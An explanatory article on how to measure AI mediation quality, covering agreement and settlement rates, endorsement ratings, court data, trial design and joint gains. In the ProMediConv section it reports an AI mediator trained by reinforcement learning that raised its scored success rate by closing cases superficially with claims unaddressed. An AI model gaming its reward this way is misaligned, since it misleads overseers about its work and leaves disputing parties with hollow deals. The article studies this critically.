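# Agreement rates and participant endorsement as measures of AI mediation quality

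## AI mediators and the two scores they are judged by

AI mediation uses an artificial intelligence system to help people who disagree reach an agreement or a shared statement. The system, called an AI mediator, now almost always runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can read what people write and reply in ordinary prose. Like a human mediator, and unlike a judge or an arbitrator, it cannot impose a result on the people involved.

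One of the two jobs that the term "AI mediator" covers is writing a consensus statement, a text meant to express what a group can jointly accept. For example, five people might disagree about lowering the voting age to 16. Each writes a paragraph explaining their view, and the AI mediator drafts a statement for the whole group. The members criticise the draft, and the mediator revises it. The members never talk to one another directly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how this procedure works in the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind built for the purpose.

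The other job is to help disputing parties reach a deal. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play the seller in a dispute, by text chat, against a buyer played by a language model. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew and believed that the wrong one had arrived. The seller said the buyer had misread the listing and refused a refund, and each had posted a bad review of the other. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had no mediator. The mediator could step in after any message. Once the two sides had exchanged eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away. The AI mediator proposed one deal in which the buyer would return the jersey at the buyer's own expense for a full refund, and both sides would then post neutral updates to their reviews.

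### Agreement rates and endorsement ratings

The usual score for disputes is the agreement rate, the share of mediated cases that end in an agreement. Courts call it the settlement rate. Some researchers instead report the impasse rate, the share that end without an agreement. In the jersey experiment, 29 of the 55 disputes with an AI mediator (53 percent) ended in a deal, compared with 21 of 50 (42 percent) with a human mediator and 27 of 59 (46 percent) with none. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance in samples this small (p = 0.53), so the experiment leaves open whether the AI mediator raised the agreement rate.

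Participants don't sign a consensus statement, so evaluators ask them about it. An endorsement rating is a participant's score for how far they agree with a statement or accept an outcome. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine received higher endorsement ratings than human mediators writing for the same kind of small group.

Evaluators like both scores for understandable reasons. The scores cost little, since a count or a single survey question needs no panel of experts. They are available when the session ends, whereas finding out whether the seller paid the refund would take weeks and a second round of contact. They also let the parties judge the result, which fits mediation ethics. Mediators generally hold that the parties should settle their dispute voluntarily and on their own terms, a principle known as self-determination.

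Much current research has the first two advantages but not the last. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, measure the share of legal disputes that an AI mediator resolves within 20 turns, but language models play the disputing parties and another model decides whether the case counts as resolved. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) likewise has a model grade the degree of consensus in a simulated dialogue, from "very low" to "very high". Both measures take the form of agreement scores, but no real parties are involved, so researchers who use them can't claim to be respecting anyone's judgement.

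### Proxies, and what happens when someone optimises them

Both scores are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the quality one cares about. In mediation, that quality is something like an outcome that serves the people involved, that they chose freely and that lasts. No instrument measures this directly.

Using a proxy is normal and often harmless, but a measure tends to stop tracking quality once people or systems optimise for it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A mediator who listens well and finds a good trade will usually get more agreements, so the agreement rate ordinarily rises and falls with the quality of mediation. But other things also raise the agreement rate, such as skipping the hardest issue. Someone looking for ways to raise the rate will find these too, and they are often easier than mediating well.

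Wei and colleagues' benchmark measures both a mediator's success rate and how far each simulated party moves along a four-step scale of behaviour, adapted from a psychological model of how people change. In the runs of one general-purpose model not trained to mediate, the two measures correlated at 0.68. The researchers then trained their own mediator in two stages. In the first, it imitated dialogues reconstructed from real cases, which raised its success rate from 69 to 77 percent and the parties' average movement by a fifth. In the second, it learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with rewards based on a language model's judgement of how fully it had resolved the dispute. The success rate rose to 91 percent, but the parties' movement rose by only about 2 percent. More movement was possible, since the model that wrote the mediator's messages had moved the parties further without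 any of this training, using a more elaborate prompt. Wei and colleagues also describe dialogues in which the mediator reached a superficial agreement and closed the case with some claims unaddressed, which they call "Short-cut Resolution". Because the parties were simulated and the judge was automated, we can't infer from these results how often real disputants would meet the problem, but the two measures did diverge during reinforcement learning, the stage where Goodhart's law would lead one to expect it.

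Much depends on whether someone uses a score to describe a system, choose between systems, or train one.

Describing a system is the least risky use of a score. The 53 percent agreement rate in the jersey disputes is a fact about 55 conversations, whether or not the deals were good. Using the rate to choose a system is riskier, because a court or company that picks the AI mediator with the highest rate selects for skill but also for anything else that raises the rate, including luck (an 11-point gap between two groups of about fifty cases can easily be noise). Training on a score is riskier still, because it optimises the system itself. The reinforcement learning stage in the ProMediConv work ran for 1,000 practice cases, each nudging the mediator towards whatever had scored well. The Habermas Machine's developers also trained its components on participants' rankings and ratings of statements.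 Pay puts a weaker form of the same pressure on human mediators. Hale and Gratch paid theirs a bonus only if the dispute ended in agreement, though its size depended on how much of the possible joint value the deal realised.

### Why courts count settlements

Human mediators have long been judged by a score, most visibly in court-connected mediation, which a court orders, refers cases to or runs itself. In England and Wales, the courts service, HMCTS, offers people with a defended small claim a free one-hour telephone appointment with a mediator before any hearing. The mediators are trained HMCTS staff who speak to each side in turn. In 2021, when parties could still decline, the mediators conducted 20,831 mediations and settled 55 percent, according to Kluwer Mediation Blog's *A nudge to mediate* (2023). The government has since made mediation compulsory for many claims of up to £10,000.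 *Mediation* (Sackman, 2026), a justice minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, reports 19,536 settlements from 56,268 mediations between August 2024 and August 2025, or about 35 percent.

The government counts settlements because they save money and judges' time. When it announced the compulsory scheme in *New justice reforms to free up vital court capacity* (2023), it promised to free up to 5,000 sitting days a year, a sitting day being a day on which a judge hears cases. The Ministry of Justice lists the settlement rate among the key assumptions behind its estimates of the scheme's effects. According to Sackman's answer, officials expected a 15 percent rate to save 1,400 sitting days a year and benefit businesses by £25 million, while a 55 percent rate would save 5,200 days and benefit them by £92 million. Each extra percentage point therefore saves roughly 95 sitting days.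 The settlement rate measures very nearly what the institution paying the mediators wants, but it is a proxy for what the parties want.

Hazel Genn, a professor at University College London, objected in her Hamlyn Lectures of December 2008 that mediation "is not about just settlement". "It is just about settlement," she said, meaning that the process aims only to settle cases, whether or not the settlement is fair. Joshua Rozenberg, who reported the remark in the Law Gazette, called the lectures excoriating. Genn was criticising government policy more than the practice of individual mediators. Spending on the criminal courts had grown, and ministers had saved money on civil justice by moving cases out of public courts and into private dispute resolution. She still thought mediation an important supplement to the courts. In *ADR and civil justice*, the chapter on the same theme in the published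 lectures, Genn (2014) cites her decade of evaluating court schemes, during which she talked to litigants who had chosen mediation, turned it down or felt forced into it.

Her point implies that a fair settlement and a bare one count equally toward a settlement rate.

Mediators disputed the charge. *Mediation and Social Norms* (Irvine, 2009), a reply by a writer on mediation who had heard one of the lectures, objects above all to her assertion that mediators have no interest in justice and fairness. Irvine thinks many mediators bring their own standards to a dispute, even though they talk as if they didn't. Irvine borrows a scheme from the legal scholar Ellen Waldman. In "norm-generating" mediation, the parties supply all the standards. A "norm-educating" mediator tells them what the law says, or what is known about the welfare of children, and leaves the choice to them. A "norm-advocating"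 mediator insists that the agreement respect certain norms, as when a hospital's ethics mediator helps a medical team respond to a patient's decision to end treatment.

This also affects how to measure mediation quality, which Irvine's article had little need to discuss. If only the parties' own standards count, their acceptance of a deal is close to being the quality itself, so the agreement rate measures it rather well. If some outside standard applies, two parents can happily agree to an arrangement that is bad for their child, and it will still count as a success in the agreement rate. Evaluators need to know which kind of mediation an AI system is supposed to perform before they can learn much from its agreement rate.

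The courts' experience applies to AI mediation because the arrangement is so similar. In both, a third party with no power to decide tries to bring people to agreement, and whoever runs the service counts the agreements. Courts have also done this with real disputes, on a far larger scale than any AI experiment. They may soon host AI mediation themselves. In CBA National Magazine, Jason Ward's *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (2026) calls for Canadian courts to host AI-assisted family mediation. India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, is more reserved. Choudhury's *AI can assist mediation but can never replace a human mediator* (2026) reports his view that AI can make mediation cheaper and more efficient but cannot replace the human mediator.

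The parallel is weaker for consensus statements. Courts want to clear their caseloads, and any settlement helps them do that, but a group's endorsement of a statement does not. The designers of consensus tools want common ground, which Tessler and colleagues describe as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. They intend the statement as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision, and even a text saying that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another can count as success. Evidence from the courts about pressure to settle therefore applies most directly to AI mediators that handle disputes, and applying it to those that write for groups needs more care.

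### What might go wrong, and what the scores get right

Critics of the two scores point to three possible failures, each of which an evaluator can test for. An AI mediator might propose compromises so vague that people can accept them while still disagreeing. It might pressure people into agreements when they would otherwise have walked away. Or it might produce fragile deals that the parties accept at first but then fail to carry out or soon dispute again.

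The evidence so far is mixed, even for a single system. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might lead to short, bland statements, but report that the Habermas Machine's statements were informative in small groups. In surveys afterwards, participants in those groups almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view.

There is also a good case for these scores. Without an agreement, there is nothing to carry out. An impasse over the jersey leaves the buyer with no refund and both sides with a bad review. The parties also know their own interests best. Before the jersey dispute began, Hale and Gratch asked each seller to divide 100 points among the issues according to how much each one mattered. Sellers gave avoiding a refund 39 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so sellers in the same position differed widely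 over what a good deal would be. An outside expert grading the outcome would have had to guess how much each issue mattered to a particular seller.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), a study of AI mediators in online flame wars, uses neither of the usual scores. Instead, a language model grades each mediation from 1 to 10 against principles that other models drafted and people then refined. Such a judge might well detect an empty compromise that everyone was happy to accept. But it also replaces the parties' idea of good mediation with somebody else's, which self-determination was meant to prevent. An evaluator who marks down a deal that both sides wanted should give them evidence that the wording was empty, that someone pressured them, or that the deal later failed.

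## How to count agreements

People who quote an agreement rate often leave out what they divided by. Suppose a court has 1,000 cases eligible for mediation. Judges refer 400 of them, 250 reach a session, and 150 of those end in agreement. The mediators would report a rate of 60 percent (150 of the 250 cases they saw). A court manager who counts from referral would report 37.5 percent (150 of 400), and a minister who wants to know how much of the eligible caseload the programme settles would report 15 percent (150 of 1,000). All three figures are correct, but programmes' rates are comparable only if they are counted from the same stage.

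Cases drop out of real programmes in the same way. Clarke, Ellen and McCormick (1995), in *Court-Ordered Civil Case Mediation in North Carolina*, evaluated a pilot scheme in which the state's superior court judges could order the parties in a civil case to attend mediation. More than half the cases were negligence claims, mainly over road accidents. The researchers traced 349 eligible cases in four counties. Judges ordered mediation in 260, sessions took place in 171, and 76 settled in those sessions. Those 76 were 44 percent of the mediated cases, 29 percent of those ordered to mediate and 22 percent of those eligible. Of the 178 cases that never reached a session, 58 percent settled through ordinary negotiation between the lawyers.

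The choice of denominator also affected how the counties compared. Surry County settled 50 percent of its mediated cases and Cumberland County 43.5 percent. But Surry mediated 74 percent of its eligible cases and Cumberland only 31 percent, so mediation settled about 37 percent of all eligible cases in Surry and 13 percent in Cumberland. Clarke and colleagues think Surry's persistent court staff and a senior judge who championed mediation probably explain part of the gap. An AI mediator that behaved the same way in two courthouses could show a similar gap between them.

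The steps before an agreement are different for an AI tool open to the public. One person starts a case, and the tool invites the other, who accepts or ignores the invitation. Both then exchange messages until they agree, give up or stop replying. A developer who counts only the conversations that both people finished leaves out everyone who gave up on the mediator, and some of them may have given up because the mediator was bad.

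### Partial and late agreements

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an agreement. Hann and Baar's 2001 evaluation of compulsory mediation in Ontario, included in the US Resolution Systems Institute's digest *General Civil*, shows how this can change a comparison. In Ottawa, 41 percent of cases settled fully and 13 percent partially, compared with 38 and 21 percent in Toronto. Ottawa's agreement rate is three percentage points higher than Toronto's if only full settlements count, but five points lower if partial ones are included.

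A partial agreement can settle most of a dispute or very little of it. Two firms that agree on the sum owed but not on a payment date have nearly finished, while two neighbours who agree only to split the cost of a survey still have to settle the boundary. It is best to report full and partial agreements separately and to list the issues left open. An AI mediator that breaks a dispute into issues makes it easy to report the share resolved, but that share gives a trivial issue the same weight as the one that brought the parties to mediation.

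Cases that settle after the session are a bigger problem for counting because there are so many of them. In North Carolina, 90 of the 171 mediated cases ended in impasse, and 63 percent of those settled later. Adding them to the 76 that settled at the session raises the rate from 44 to 78 percent. Resolution Systems Institute also summarises a 2019 study by Vidal, Kaasa and Harmon of 4,083 cases that a court in Washington, DC assigned to mediation, where the possible rates are even further apart. Only 12 percent of assigned cases settled at mediation, but 45 percent settled before it and 21 percent afterwards.

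| Settlements counted | Worked example | North Carolina | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the session, as a share of mediated cases | 60% | 44% | 29% |
| At the session, as a share of referred cases | 37.5% | 29% | 12% |
| At the session, as a share of eligible cases | 15% | 22% | – |
| At or after the session, as a share of mediated cases | – | 78% | 77% |

A mediator may deserve some credit for a late settlement, for example when the session narrows the gap between the parties and their lawyers close it by phone a week later. But many of these cases would have settled anyway, and the longer the evaluator waits, the more such cases the count will include. A sensible rule is to fix a window in advance, say 30 days, and report settlements within it separately from those reached in the session.

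Researchers have not used a common rule for counting agreements. *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases* (Wissler, 2004) reviewed more than 50 studies of court programmes. Some studies counted only full settlements reached by the end of the session, others included any settlement before trial, and others did not make their definition clear. Late agreements are especially easy to miss with an AI mediator because the log stops when the parties close the chat, so the developer will record an impasse even if they settle by phone that evening.

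### The minimum data to publish

A reader can recalculate a rate only if the programme publishes the counts behind it. Welsh (2021), in *But Is It Good*, sets out five "bare bones" items that courts should collect and report:

- how many cases are eligible for mediation or another form of dispute resolution
- how many cases the court refers to each process
- how many cases go through each process
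- how many cases, or what percentage, settle in each process
- whether litigants think the process and outcome were fair, whether they felt in control of the outcome, and whether they trust the court

The first four items are enough to calculate every rate in the example at the start of this section. The fifth has to come from the litigants, because two programmes with identical counts could have treated them very differently.

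Welsh, a law professor at Texas A&M University, then reviewed the public reports of every US state court system and found that no state reported all five items. Georgia and Idaho published no figures on their civil courts' work. About a third of states gave only the number of cases coming in and going out, sometimes with the number pending. Thirteen had a category for settlements or voluntary dismissals, but it was not always usable. Michigan, for example, combined settled cases with uncontested ones and those that one side lost by default. Only Florida and Illinois published dispute-resolution figures that a reader could match to the state's overall civil caseload, and only Florida did so for mediation, because the Illinois figures concern arbitration, in which a third party issues a decision. Some federal courts did better, including the Northern and Central Districts of California, which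 reported all five items every year.

When Welsh wrote, New York was preparing to collect more data, with separate outcome codes for full agreements, partial agreements, withdrawn cases, no-shows and cases that the parties settled on their own. Welsh also wants courts to record the terms of each settlement and the demographics of the parties and mediators, because no one can tell from the five basic items whether some groups consistently get worse deals.

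Operators of AI mediators have less excuse than courts for missing data, since their software can log referrals, sessions and agreements automatically. Eligible cases are harder for them to count because nobody keeps a register of separating couples who could have used an app and didn't, so the best available starting point may be the number of people who opened a case. In a benchmark, the researchers decide eligibility when they choose the test disputes, and they should say which kinds they left out.

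### Comparison with unmediated cases

Even an accurate count of agreements doesn't show whether mediation produced them. Most civil cases end without a trial, with or without mediation, so a settlement rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for similar cases that had no mediator.

In Wissler's review, most studies of small claims mediation reported settlement rates between 47 and 78 percent. Most rates were between 27 and 63 percent for larger civil cases, and between 29 and 47 percent for appeals programmes. The programmes handled different disputes at different stages, so the higher rates don't show that small claims mediators are more skilled. Small claims mediation usually took place on the day of the trial, and anyone who failed to settle went before a judge within hours. A settlement at that point probably replaces a trial more often than one reached months earlier, when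 the lawyers still have plenty of time to negotiate.

Eight of the studies of larger civil cases compared settlement or trial rates for cases referred to mediation with those for unmediated cases. Four found that the referred cases settled somewhat more often, or went to trial or judgment somewhat less often. The other four found no difference.

North Carolina's superior court scheme was among those with no difference. In three counties, Clarke and colleagues randomly assigned newly filed cases either to a group that judges could send to mediation or to a control group that they were not supposed to send. About 72 percent of contested cases settled in both groups, and the scheme did not significantly reduce the trial rate of about 10 percent. The mediators settled 44 percent of the cases they saw without measurably increasing total settlements. It seems the lawyers would otherwise have settled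 those cases themselves. The scheme did save time, as the median case finished in 360 days in the mediation group and 407 in the control group.

In a separate North Carolina evaluation, Clarke, Valente and Mace (1992) studied community programmes in which volunteers mediated minor criminal complaints. According to Resolution Systems Institute, they compared three counties with programmes to three similar counties without them. The trial rate fell in one of the three programme counties and did not change in the other two.

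Ohio's results show how high the baseline can be. Wissler's 2002 study of nine courts, *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases*, reports that 45 percent of mediated cases settled fully at mediation. In the pilot courts that assigned cases at random, 96 percent of cases sent to mediation eventually settled or were dismissed, compared with 94 percent of the others. The trial rates were 3 and 2 percent, respectively. Court records did not reliably separate settlements from dismissals, which weakens the comparison. Trials were also so rare that, by a standard calculation, a study would need nearly 4,000 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the trial rate from 3 to 2 percent.

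A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, can make up for some of this weakness. *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* (Lawrence, Nugent and Scarfone, Department of Justice Canada, 2007) combined settlement results from 20 programmes and found an average effect of +0.11, where zero means no difference between mediated and comparison cases. Read as a correlation, this is a small effect. If the two groups were the same size and half of all cases settled, it would mean settlement rates of about 55 percent for mediated cases and 45 percent for comparison cases.

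The ten programmes with random assignment averaged +0.12, so the effect does not seem to come only from badly matched groups. The six with matched comparison groups averaged +0.06, which was not statistically significant. The effect compared with litigated cases that had been eligible for mediation was +0.02, also not significant. Mediation probably raises settlement a little on average, but particular programmes, like North Carolina's, may not raise it at all.

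An evaluator of an AI mediator should also expect many pairs to reach a deal without a mediator, as nearly half did in the jersey experiment. The right comparison depends on the decision being made. A court thinking of replacing its human mediators needs to compare the AI with them, while one that offers no mediation needs to compare it with leaving people to negotiate alone, perhaps over the same chat channel, because getting two people to write to each other may be enough to settle some disputes.

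### Willing parties and easy cases

Comparisons are misleading when the mediated cases were already more likely to settle. This problem, called selection, can come from the parties' willingness to mediate. In a North Carolina experiment, judges broke the rules by ordering mediation in ten control cases, presumably because the parties had asked for it. All ten settled at least in part, compared with fewer than half of the ordinary mediated cases.

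England's small claims service may show the same thing on a larger scale. After mediation became compulsory for many claims, its settlement rate fell by 20 percentage points, but the number of settlements a year rose by about 70 percent. The rate probably fell because the service started seeing people who would previously have refused mediation, so the fall alone is not good evidence that the service got worse.

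Some evidence conflicts with this. Wissler's 2004 review includes six studies that compared voluntary with court-ordered mediation in small claims and larger civil cases, and four of them found no difference in settlement rates. Surry County, which mediated most of its cases, had a slightly higher success rate than Cumberland, which mediated fewer than a third. If willingness mattered a great deal, Surry's rate should have been lower. The Canadian meta-analysis found an average effect of +0.14 for voluntary programmes and +0.08 for court-ordered ones. That gap could come from selection or from mediation working better on people who want it.

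Some cases are also easier to settle than others. Wissler found that settlement was more likely when the parties' positions started closer together and when the defendant disputed liability less, but hostility between the parties was unrelated to settlement in the studies that examined it. An evaluator checking whether an AI mediator had easy cases should therefore record the opening offers and whether either side already admits owing something, rather than rely on how angry the messages sound.

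A mediator who takes more hard cases can have a lower overall agreement rate despite being better at both easy and hard ones. Suppose mediator A handles 80 easy disputes and 20 hard ones, and settles 70 percent of the easy and 30 percent of the hard. Mediator B handles 20 easy disputes and 80 hard ones, and settles 75 percent of the easy and 35 percent of the hard. B settles a larger share of each kind, but A's overall rate is 62 percent and B's is 43 percent. A court that hired by overall rate would choose A, and a court that paid by overall rate would give B a reason to turn hard cases away.

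People can make the same mistake with AI tools. When both people have chosen to use an app, they have already agreed that they want to settle and are willing to let software help, so the app's agreement rate is poor evidence of how it would do with a defendant whom a court orders to use it. If a tool screens out complicated disputes or hands them to a human, its agreement rate will be inflated further and human mediators will look worse by comparison.

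### What random assignment fixes

Random assignment removes selection bias because chance decides which cases get the mediator. With enough cases, both groups will contain similar shares of willing parties and easy disputes, and will also be similar in ways nobody recorded. But of the 15 studies of larger civil cases with a comparison group in Wissler's review, only four randomly assigned cases to mediation or no mediation.

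Random assignment protects a comparison of the groups as they were drawn, but evaluators can easily lose that protection by removing cases afterwards. Many cases in North Carolina's mediation group never reached a session. Clarke and colleagues still compared the whole groups, because dropping those cases would have removed the ones that settle early from the mediation group but not from the control group. Two Ohio courts excluded unsuitable types of case from the mediation group after the random draw, but these remained in the comparison group. Wissler therefore had to restrict the analysis to types of case that were eligible in every court.

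Comparing whole groups understates the effect of mediation on those who attend. If mediation raises the settlement rate by ten percentage points among those who attend, and half the group attends, the difference between the groups will be only five points. An analyst can divide by the attendance rate to recover the ten points, but only by assuming that the order to mediate had no effect on those who stayed away. That assumption looks doubtful in North Carolina. Cases in the mediation group that settled without mediation took a median of 363 days, against 381 for all settled cases in the control group, apparently because an approaching session prompted the lawyers to negotiate.

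Randomising does not make a result apply to people outside the trial. If a developer recruits volunteers and gives a random half of them an AI mediator, the difference in agreement rates is a fair estimate of the mediator's effect for volunteers only. Similarly, researchers can run the same simulated dispute with and without the mediator, which no court can do with a real one, but the result holds only for simulated parties.

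A court that wants to know how an AI mediator would affect its own caseload could offer the tool to a random half of all eligible cases. It would then compare the agreement rate in that half, including cases where people ignored the offer, with the rate in the other half. The difference will usually be much smaller than the tool's agreement rate among its users.

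## How to tell whether an agreement was worth making

A good trial can show how many extra agreements a mediator produced, but not whether those agreements left the parties better off. To judge that, an evaluator also needs to know each party's walk-away value and the joint gains. A party's walk-away value is what it can expect without an agreement, which negotiation textbooks call the BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). Joint gains are the total value an agreement gives the parties, judged by their own priorities.

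Suppose a joiner builds a counter for a café and delivers it two weeks late, and the café owner refuses to pay the £1,000 bill. If they don't settle, they will go to court. After costs and lost time, the joiner expects to end up with £700, and the owner expects to be £850 out of pocket. They are negotiating how much the owner pays and whether the joiner also puts up some shelves, which would cost the joiner £50 and be worth £300 to the owner. The table shows how much better or worse off each would be than in court.

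| Deal | Joiner | Café owner | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner pays £775, no shelves | +£75 | +£75 | +£150 |
| Owner pays £900, joiner adds shelves | +£150 | +£250 | +£400 |
| Owner pays £600, no shelves | −£100 | +£250 | +£150 |

The £775 deal leaves both of them better off than court would, but it misses £250 in gains because nobody thought of the shelves. The £600 deal is worse for the joiner than no deal at all. Each of the three deals would count as one success in an agreement rate. Measuring only joint gains is not enough either, since the £775 and £600 deals have the same total. An evaluator has to check first that each party gained, and then how much they gained together.

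People often miss trades like the one involving the shelves. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a 1996 paper by Thompson and Hrebec, which showed that negotiators routinely fail to spot ways of helping both sides, even in cooperative settings. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures how much value negotiators miss in cases adapted from business school courses. If a deal is worth *u* to a party and walking away is worth *b*, the party's surplus is *u* − *b*. The "total pie" is the sum of the two parties' surpluses, and the deal's efficiency is that sum divided by the largest pie possible in the case. The £775 deal has an efficiency of 150/400, or 37.5 percent.

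In a job negotiation with several issues, 23 pairs of MBA students averaged 87 percent of the possible value. Two of Google's models, each negotiating against a copy of itself, reached a deal in all 20 attempts. An evaluator looking only at agreement rates would have missed that Gemini 3 Pro's deals averaged 95 percent of the possible value, while those of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 75 percent.

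### Joint gains in the jersey experiment

In the jersey disputes, Hale and Gratch also tested whether an AI mediator helps people find such trades. The buyer was always GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the AI mediator combined two newer ones. GPT-5 mini read each message and rated from one to ten whether to intervene. If the score was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. The 50 human mediators, recruited online, had nearly the same instructions as the AI. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue.

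The parties had four issues to settle: the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review and apologies. Hale and Gratch scored the outcome for each party with this formula:

U = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + w₄ℓ₄

Here w is the number of points, out of 100, that the party gave an issue beforehand, and ℓ is how well the party did on it, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A partial refund counts as 0.5. Adding the buyer's and seller's scores gives their "joint points".

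Trades can add more when the two sides care about different things. Hale and Gratch call this scope for trading integrative potential (IP), and they measure it by comparing the buyer's list of weights, B, with the seller's, S:

IP = 1 − (B · S) / (‖B‖ × ‖S‖)

B · S is the sum of the products of the two sides' weights on each issue. ‖B‖ is the square root of the sum of B's squared weights, and ‖S‖ is the same for S. IP is 0 if both sides weight the issues in the same proportions and 1 if they care about entirely different issues.

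The simulated buyer always put 57 points on the refund, 14 on keeping its own review, 16 on removing the seller's review and 13 on an apology. A seller with the sample's average weights (39, 30, 16 and 15 on the same issues) would have an IP of 0.08, because both sides care most about the refund. A seller who put 80 points on getting the buyer's review removed, 10 on the refund and 5 on each of the others would have an IP of 0.64. That seller could give the buyer a refund in exchange for removing the review. IP measures how differently the two sides weight the issues, but not how many points a trade would add.

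The experiment did not show any effect on agreement, but Hale and Gratch did find a difference in emotion. They had another model, GPT-4.1, rate the emotion in the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale after the AI mediator's messages (p < 0.01). It did not change significantly after the human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where GPT-5 mini would have intervened.

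This finding is weaker than the p-value suggests. The score combined anger, fear and sadness. GPT-4.1's ratings of anger correlated moderately with people's (0.58), but its ratings of fear and sadness barely correlated at all (0.03 and 0.10). For anger alone, the difference between conditions was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

The results also suggest that the AI mediator's advantage over the human ones in joint points grew as integrative potential rose, but this pattern was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). It was significant for the seller's own points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). Hale and Gratch left the unmediated disputes out of this analysis, so it can't show whether the AI mediator found more value than the parties would have found alone.

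If the advantage is real, it is probably because the AI mediator proposed more trades. It suggested one at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators (p < 0.001). One AI message offered the parties a choice of two complete packages, while one human mediator said only that both sides would have to make some compromises. Hale and Gratch say further studies are needed to confirm this explanation.

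Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real disputes. The buyer was a language model, the sellers were playing a role, and professional mediators might have done much better than the novices. Real parties also don't give their mediator a numerical list of priorities. The sellers' priorities were not stable either. When Hale and Gratch asked for them again afterwards, the average rank correlation with the original answers was 0.58. A deal that fitted a seller's priorities before the dispute may therefore have fitted them less well an hour later.

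### How many disputes a fair test needs

The agreement rate was 52.7 percent with the AI mediator and 45.8 percent with no mediator. This gap of about 7 percentage points was not statistically significant, but there were too few disputes to rule out an effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −11 to +25 points, so AI mediation might have lowered the agreement rate moderately or raised it a great deal.

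Researchers can work out in advance how many disputes they need. If the true agreement rates are p₁ and p₂, the number in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, meaning the study would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. With the two rates above, n comes to about 800 disputes per group. With groups of 55 and 59, the actual study had only about a 12 percent chance of detecting the gap. Detecting the larger gap between the AI and human mediators, about 11 points, would take about 340 disputes per group. The emotion analysis needed fewer people because it compared each seller's messages with their earlier ones, which removes much of the variation between people.

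Halving the gap quadruples the required number, but 800 per group is practical. Paying 1,600 sellers the experiment's base rate of $3.50 would cost $5,600 before bonuses and fees, and England's small claims service conducts 1,600 mediations in under two weeks.

### What walking away is worth

Hale and Gratch gave both parties zero points whenever either walked away, so joint points partly measure the agreement rate. If every deal in the experiment had been worth 100 joint points, the AI-mediated disputes would have averaged 53 points and the human-mediated ones 42, only because more of the AI-mediated disputes ended in a deal. An evaluator should therefore report the average value of the deals separately from the average over all disputes.

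Zero is also too low a score for a seller who reaches an impasse. By the experiment's own formula, a seller with average weights who walks away gets 39 points for keeping the money and 16 for leaving the negative review of the buyer up, or 55 in total. The buyer, who keeps only its own review, gets 14. Suppose a mediator persuades the seller to give a full refund if both reviews come down. The buyer then gets 73 points and the seller 30, so joint points rise from 69 to 103 even though the seller loses 25. Because the experiment scores an impasse as zero, this deal counts as a gain for both sides.

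A better deal was possible, in which the seller gives a full refund, the buyer removes its review and apologises, and the seller's review stays up. The seller then gets 61 points and the buyer 57, so both do better than they would by walking away. This comparison assumes that nothing else happens after an impasse. A real buyer might dispute the card payment, which would make walking away worth less to the seller.

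Payment, like the scoring, favored agreement. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra for a good deal and nothing extra for walking away. Such incentives are common. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, cite a meta-analysis in which 64 percent of the results came from studies that rewarded negotiators only if they agreed. Instructions also affect how often people agree. In one pair of experiments they describe, the impasse rate fell from 29 percent to about 1 percent after the researchers added a sentence telling participants that their goal was to reach a valuable agreement.

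Yet impasses are often intentional. Schweinsberg and colleagues surveyed people about their most recent negotiation that ended without a deal. Both sides had wanted the impasse in 17 percent of cases, and one side had in another 39 percent. They recommend assigning a value to an impasse in the analysis only if the instructions gave negotiators a walk-away value. Otherwise, researchers should report the number of impasses and analyse the deals separately. The jersey instructions gave sellers no walk-away value, so by this advice the analysis should not have included the zeros. The zeros are defensible as a record of what participants earned, but not as an estimate of what an impasse would be worth to a real seller.

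### Agreement bias

People take deals worse than their walk-away values even when nobody pays them to agree, a tendency known as agreement bias. Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson studied it in two experiments, reported in *The agreement bias in negotiation* (2010) and published in 2014 as *Avoiding the Agreement Trap*. Participants negotiated a property sale in which the two sides' interests were incompatible, so the best result was an impasse. Teams of two or three walked away significantly more often than people negotiating alone.

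Cohen and colleagues found some support for two explanations. One is faulty judgement, since the side with the most information to process benefited most from an extra teammate. The other is a wish to be liked, since people negotiating alone came across as more agreeable, and agreeable negotiators were more likely to reach a deal. Both are relevant to AI mediation because a person settling a dispute in a chat window is usually alone, and there may be nobody except the AI mediator to point out a bad deal.

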